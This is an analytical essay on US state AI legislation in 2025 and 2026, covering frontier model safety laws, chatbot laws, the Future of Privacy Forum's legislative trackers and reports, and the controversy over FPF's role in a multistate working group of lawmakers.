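California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced the RAISE Act's 2025 text with one close to California's, so the contrast FPF drew between a cost test and a revenue test no longer exists. Large developers must register with New York State by 1 January 2027 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the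 state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the law.

Audit requirements have also returned. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. It adds a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). In September, California passed its own laws on standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Even the shutdown requirement has some support again. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's governor said the state could require an AI "kill switch". FPF's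 account of what legislators had dropped was accurate in October 2025 but a poor guide to what they would do next.

### Chatbot laws in 2025

Seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber in 2025, and five passed both. Gluck and colleagues contrast this with 2024, when governors signed none. Newsom later vetoed one of the five, AB 1064, leaving four. The zero for 2024 depends on what counts as a chatbot bill. Utah's SB 149, which FPF covered in its 2024 report, became law that year and requires businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI rather than a person. Maine's 2025 chatbot law has a similar requirement.

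| Law | Chatbots covered | When users must be told it is AI | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Every three hours for minors | Publish protocols on suicide and self-harm |
| Maine LD 1727 | Chatbots that could pass for a person | No set time | None |
| New York S-3008C | AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
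| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | Before use and whenever the user asks | Label advertising; do not sell identifiable health data |

Gluck and colleagues link the new interest to lawsuits over children's use of companion chatbots, including one by a Florida parent whose teenage son killed himself, allegedly after a Character.AI chatbot encouraged him. Disclosing that a chatbot is software would do little by itself in such a case, because a user can know this and still become attached to it. The self-harm protocols in California and New York deal with the danger more directly, though New York requires only "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts, which gives companies much discretion.

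The definitions also differ. Maine's covers software that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which would include an airline's customer service bot. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it probably wouldn't cover the same bot.

### How to read the 2026 tracker

The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker of 2026 chatbot bills lists each bill's state, number, lead sponsor and status, and shows who can enforce it. Nineteen columns show the bill's provisions under five headings: disclosure and transparency, age assurance and access controls, content safety, harm prevention, and data protection.

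Michigan's SB 760, by Democratic senator Polehanki, has passed one chamber. Its row has seven crosses:

- age assurance
- prohibited content for minors
- humanised or emotional systems
- harm to others
- user engagement optimisation
- training restrictions
- limits on collecting or sharing data

The last cell reads "AG, PRA", which means that the attorney general can enforce the bill and individuals can sue under it. The columns for regular disclosures and for harm detection and response, the main duties in the 2025 laws, are empty. A chatbot bill can now differ considerably from FPF's 2025 description, though a single row can't establish a trend.

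A cross shows only that a bill deals with a subject. Of two bills with a cross under "age assurance", one could let users state their age while the other requires an identity document. The tracker helps readers find bills with a given kind of provision, but a company would need to read the text of each bill to know what it requires.

### The liability theme

FPF's third theme, "liability and accountability", loosely groups bills that make it easier to hold companies responsible with others that protect them. Of the eight bills in this group that passed both chambers, California's AB 316 most clearly helps people who sue. It stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

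Several other laws give companies an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts. Utah's HB 452 offers one to suppliers of mental health chatbots that keep proper documentation and a detailed safety policy. Texas's HB 149 offers one to companies that fix a violation and follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Because the defences don't require these precautions, a company can skip them if it is willing to risk a lawsuit.

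Gluck and colleagues also describe two measures to encourage AI development. Texas and Delaware created sandboxes for supervised testing in 2025, and Utah signed the first agreement under its existing programme. Montana's SB 212 establishes a "right to compute", which bars the state from restricting the development or use of AI without a "compelling government interest". It also requires critical infrastructure operators that use AI to have a risk management policy, so FPF lists the law under two themes.

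### How FPF's expectations for 2026 turned out

The 2025 report listed three areas to watch in 2026: unsettled definitions, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) and algorithmic pricing (the use of software to set prices, sometimes based on personal data). FPF also expected legislators to return to health care, companion chatbots and frontier models. It worded most of this cautiously. For example, it wrote that activity on pricing "may grow", which almost any outcome would satisfy.

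*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), a review from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, is the best independent check on FPF's expectations. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Companion chatbots were the most active subject, with 14 new laws. Eight came from states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, and six from states where Democrats did. FPF had expected more chatbot bills but left them out of its three areas to watch, so it underestimated the year's biggest change.

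Federal pressure may explain part of that growth. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws listed child safety among the subjects federal officials should leave to the states. Brennen suggests that this made chatbot laws a safer choice for legislators, though he thinks the subject would have attracted attention anyway. FPF published its report two months before the order.

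The expectation about pricing was fairly accurate. Connecticut and Nebraska were among several states that limited or regulated the use of AI in pricing. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Illinois followed California and New York in regulating frontier models, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

Jones, writing for the trade association that wants a single national law, reports that companies still face different definitions from state to state. But the differences narrowed for frontier models when New York moved to California's approach.

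AI agents do not yet appear to have become a major subject of state law. None of Brennen's eight observations is about them, and FPF had described legislation on agents as "nascent". A law on chatbots or automated decisions could still apply to an agent.

The largest omission was data centres, which none of FPF's 18 subcategories covers, although states had already passed 27 laws on them in the first half of 2025. States passed another 28 in the first half of 2026, many of which gave states more control over construction and operation.

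## Who uses the reports, and the dispute over the Forum's neutrality

State legislatures and the trade press have circulated FPF's work. In early 2025, free-market critics argued that FPF was using a working group of state lawmakers, which it helped run, to promote the laws it described. FPF denied this but left the group in February. In April, Senator Ted Cruz demanded FPF's records.

### Who has used the reports

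The Colorado legislature's website hosts a copy of the 2024 report. The National Conference of State Legislatures hosts slides previewing it, in which the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) counted about 112 relevant AI bills in some 33 states. *Connecticut Senate approves AI bill* (2024), a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, pointed readers to FPF's outline of Connecticut's SB 2. FPF lets anyone share and adapt its public materials with attribution, according to a notice in the report by Gluck and colleagues.

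These cases show that people who work on state AI law could readily find FPF's analysis, but not that it changed a bill. Colorado passed its AI Act four months before the 2024 report came out, so the report cannot have shaped the original text. It could have influenced 2025 bills, since its supplement gives sample wording for companies' duties and individuals' rights. But FPF took that wording from existing bills, so the drafter of a later bill with the same phrase might have copied it from FPF or from the original. A sponsor's account of where the wording came from would be better evidence.

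### The working group

FPF had more direct contact with legislators through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan network for discussing AI policy. In October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) said the group included over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states.

Accounts differ on how the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group began. In *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*, Polonetsky (2025) wrote that several lawmakers asked FPF in 2023 to act as an independent facilitator. On the group's web page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, FPF says it "volunteered". Stateside's *Navigating AI Policy* credits Connecticut senator James Maroney with convening the group in September 2023, and the group's members later wrote that they had worked together since 2022. FPF may therefore have joined an effort that legislators had already begun.

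Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose the topics and agenda. Its 11 members were seven Democratic legislators, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy regulator. They included Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, who all sponsored AI bills in their states. FPF helped the committee find speakers.

Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Participants could not tell anyone else who had said what, even other FPF employees. FPF's corporate members could take part only if the steering committee invited them to speak. These rules limited corporate members' access, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check what FPF did in the meetings.

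In December 2024, 62 legislators from 32 states signed IAPP's *Open letter* (2024) in the group's name. They wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025 and planned to release draft models by the beginning of January. The letter included a link for comments, which led to the group's page on FPF's website. According to that page, the group "does not aim to advance specific policies", but individual members might release model bills and FPF might hold online meetings about them. So FPF offered to help legislators collect views on their drafts, which is more than hosting general discussions about AI. Neither document shows that FPF wrote any of the drafts.

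### The reviewers of the 2024 report

Rice and colleagues wrote in the 2024 report that helping to convene the group and working with state policymakers had given them insight into the legislative process. They also thanked six outside reviewers, noting that the names did not imply endorsement:

- James Maroney, the Connecticut senator
- Evangelos Razis and Lev Sugarman of Workday, which sells human resources software
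- Meghan Pensyl of BSA, a software industry association
- Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports
- Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group

The list balances software companies against consumer and civil rights advocates, but most of the reviewers had a stake in the bills. Maroney sponsored SB 2, one of the report's leading examples. Workday made the kind of hiring tools that such bills would regulate. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) and Consumer Reports had both testified on SB 2, and Consumer Reports wanted a tighter definition of automated decision tools so that businesses could not evade the law. The reviewers knew the subject well, but none came from the free-market groups that would soon attack these bills. The 2025 report names no outside reviewers.

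### The free-market criticism

Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, when he published *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* on 7 January 2025. Ball (2025) wrote that Colorado's act and similar bills "seem to have emerged out of" the working group, and noted that the sponsors in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas all sat on its steering committee. In his article, published on the same site three days later, Polonetsky wrote that FPF, as the group's facilitator, did not press lawmakers to adopt any approach and did not draft bills.

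On 24 January, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky described FPF as a "neutral facilitator", according to a news article excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

Ball made the criticism most fully that February in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that the bills had similar mechanisms and often identical language, that FPF staff had written supportive articles about them, and that legislators had publicly thanked FPF for its help. He also showed that Virginia's bill and the European Union's AI Act used nearly the same words to exempt certain systems, including those meant for a "narrow procedural task". In his view, FPF's role was largely to bring European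 technology regulation to American legislatures.

Ball's comparison is good evidence that Virginia's drafters borrowed from the EU's AI Act, but they could have done so without FPF, since the Act is public. He wrote that it was impossible to say who had led the creation of the bills. He also claimed that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one, but his list of similar bills, together with Colorado's act, covers the home states of only five of the committee's ten legislators. Others may have sponsored bills in earlier years. Five of the ten states with pending bills on his list had nobody on the committee.

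The critics cared about the source of the bills because they thought the model itself was bad. Ball argued that existing civil rights and consumer law could deal with discrimination after it happened, whereas these bills required paperwork in advance. He cited a European estimate that complying with the AI Act would normally add 5 to 15 percent to a company's spending on AI. He added that even a shared framework would leave companies with different rules in each state. In March the R Street Institute published a piece by Thierer describing the proposals as "copycat bills" pushed by the working group.

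In a 2025 opinion article for Fox News, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale made the more serious accusation that FPF was "busy drafting state bills". He also wrote that it had received nearly $5 million in federal funding over three financial years. He named four states where bill sponsors had connections to FPF, but gave no example of a bill or clause that FPF had written.

### FPF withdraws

Polonetsky announced on 25 February that FPF would stop supporting the working group. He wrote that "misperceptions" about it might damage FPF's wider reputation for being non-partisan. He said that lawmakers had driven the agenda, that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for its state work, and that it did not try to import European-style regulation.

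He also denied that FPF had played any role in the Texas bill, which he said Capriglione had developed with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Ball's article offers some support for this. It reports that the bill also borrowed from the EU's list of prohibited AI uses, so its drafters had evidently looked beyond the model that the other states shared. But Capriglione was on the steering committee and had signed the letter promising draft models, so he could have taken ideas from the group without any help from FPF on the text.

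### Why consumer groups objected to the bills

Consumer advocates criticised some of the same bills for being too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed Virginia's HB 2094. Its *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) objected that the bill excluded workers from its definition of consumers, exempted insurers and health care providers, covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions autonomously, and restricted people's right to sue over discrimination by AI. When Virginia's governor vetoed the bill, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) called the industry's objections misguided but saw a "silver lining" in the veto, because such a weak law would have set a dangerous standard for other states.

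The article excerpted by R Street also reports the familiar worry that companies could avoid the bills' requirements through "sufficient human review" that is only rubber-stamping. The article attributes this exemption to all the bills, but Colorado's "substantial factor" test also covered software that only assisted a person's decision.

Consumer groups did not reject the whole model either. EPIC backed Maroney's new bill in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), four days after criticising Virginia's. The bills evidently differed enough for EPIC to support one and oppose the other, which weakens the claim that the working group was spreading a single law.

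Criticism from both directions does not show that FPF is neutral. The consumer groups objected to the bills, while Thierer and Ball objected to FPF's part in spreading them. FPF could have favoured a framework that one side thought too strict and the other too weak. According to the same news article, Workday endorsed the working group's efforts while facing a lawsuit alleging discrimination connected to one of its hiring tools.

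### Senator Cruz's letter

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on 7 April 2025 and accused FPF of using its position as a mediator to support the Biden administration's AI policies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He also asked how far grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had influenced its work in the states.

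Cruz's best-documented allegation concerned a press release. In February 2024, FPF announced the two grants under a headline about advancing the White House's executive order on AI. After President Trump rescinded that order, FPF changed the headline to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and removed references to equity. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. The change suggests that FPF wanted to distance itself from Biden's policy, but it is not evidence that the grants paid for work on state bills.

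Cruz gave FPF until 21 April to answer eight requests. He wanted:

- the names of its registered lobbyists and the issues they had worked on
- the names of staff who had worked on the grants or with the working group
- a list of its meetings on AI since January 2024, with everyone who took part
- a list of documents and web pages it had changed since 5 November 2024
- its records on the grants, the US AI Safety Institute and two of Trump's executive orders

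Some of these records could have helped to check FPF's denial. For example, if the same employees had worked on the grants and with the state lawmakers, their time records might have shown which money paid for which work. FPF does not appear to have replied to Cruz publicly. Polonetsky's statement on grants and the Texas bill came six weeks before the letter.

The committee's press release made stronger claims than the letter. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* stated as fact that FPF had used federal grants to promote state AI laws, and it called FPF "a key player in the creation" of the Texas bill. It cited no document for either claim. A footnote in the letter listed measures from Virginia, Texas and Colorado as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", also without evidence of that assistance. Only Colorado's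 measure was law. Virginia's governor had vetoed HB 2094 two weeks earlier, and Capriglione had already introduced a much reduced version of his Texas bill.

Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced that Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy would hold the first meeting of a forum for state legislators on 26 September. Its format is similar to that of the earlier working group, with a steering committee of legislators and rules against attributing remarks to individuals. Stateside says the forum continues that group's efforts, while Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* calls it a new group that would give legislators a fresh start. Kshirsagar's announcement does not mention the working group.

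### FPF's support for Connecticut's bill

FPF's own statements from 2024 are the best evidence against its claim to neutrality. After Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 that April, Tatiana Rice called it a "groundbreaking step towards comprehensive AI regulation" in FPF's *Setting the Stage* and said she looked forward to working with Maroney and others to "build upon and refine this framework". On 6 May, two days before the legislative session ended, Rice (2024) asked in an opinion article in *The Connecticut Mirror* whether the state would "seize its opportunity". She acknowledged that businesses would need help to comply and that lawmakers would have to revisit the law, but her article was hardly neutral analysis.

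The group's web page says that FPF "typically does not endorse specific legislative proposals", and Polonetsky's claim that FPF did not press for any approach referred to its role as facilitator. It is hard to believe that FPF kept this role separate from arguing for a bill, because Rice did both. She was the contact for experts who wanted to address the working group and the lead author of the 2024 report, and she praised a bill sponsored by the group's chair, Maroney. He has since joined the leadership council of FPF's Center for Artificial Intelligence, according to a biography published by Lawfare.

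FPF also submitted testimony on SB 2 in February 2024. Cruz cited it to support his claim that legislators on the steering committee had introduced bills to address FPF's priorities. But the bill already existed when FPF commented on it, so the testimony cannot show that FPF prompted Maroney to introduce it.

### How the 2024 report frames the choice

The 2024 report is more balanced than Rice's public comments on SB 2. It recommends no bill, and its eight boxes of "considerations" describe practical problems and disagreements. For instance, Rice and colleagues give both industry's and advocates' objections on private lawsuits and on how large a part AI must play in a decision for a law to apply.

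The reports do offer lawmakers some general advice. They suggest considering how government and industry will oversee a growing market for AI audits, and conclude that consistent definitions and principles will be "crucial". That conclusion favours a common approach across states, which was also one of Polonetsky's hopes for the working group.

The report's structure also favours the Colorado and Connecticut model. About 14 of its 20 pages cover AI in consequential decisions, and it discusses bills on particular technologies only briefly, under the heading of "alternative" approaches. Rice and colleagues justify this by saying that legislators proposed the consequential-decisions framework most often. They count at least seven proposals in 2024 that used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and at least ten that referred to automated decision tools or technology. Even if none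 overlapped, those 17 would be only about 15 percent of the 112 relevant bills in FPF's slides. The counts are minimums and may not cover exactly the same bills as the slides, but the framework could be the most common one and still make up a small share of the total.

A larger omission is the option of passing no new law. Most of the boxes are about how to regulate AI, and none presents the argument, later made by Ball and Thierer, that states should rely on existing law. The report comes closest when it states that civil rights law already applies to AI in theory, but it then cites experts who think that law is far behind the technology. A legislator who read only this report would learn a good deal about choosing between a ban and a duty of care, but little about why a state might adopt neither.

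The 2025 report gives more space to technology, liability and the views of opponents. By then Virginia's bill had failed, Colorado had postponed its act and FPF had left the working group. The new emphasis may simply reflect what legislators were proposing, so it is weak evidence that FPF changed its approach in response to the criticism.
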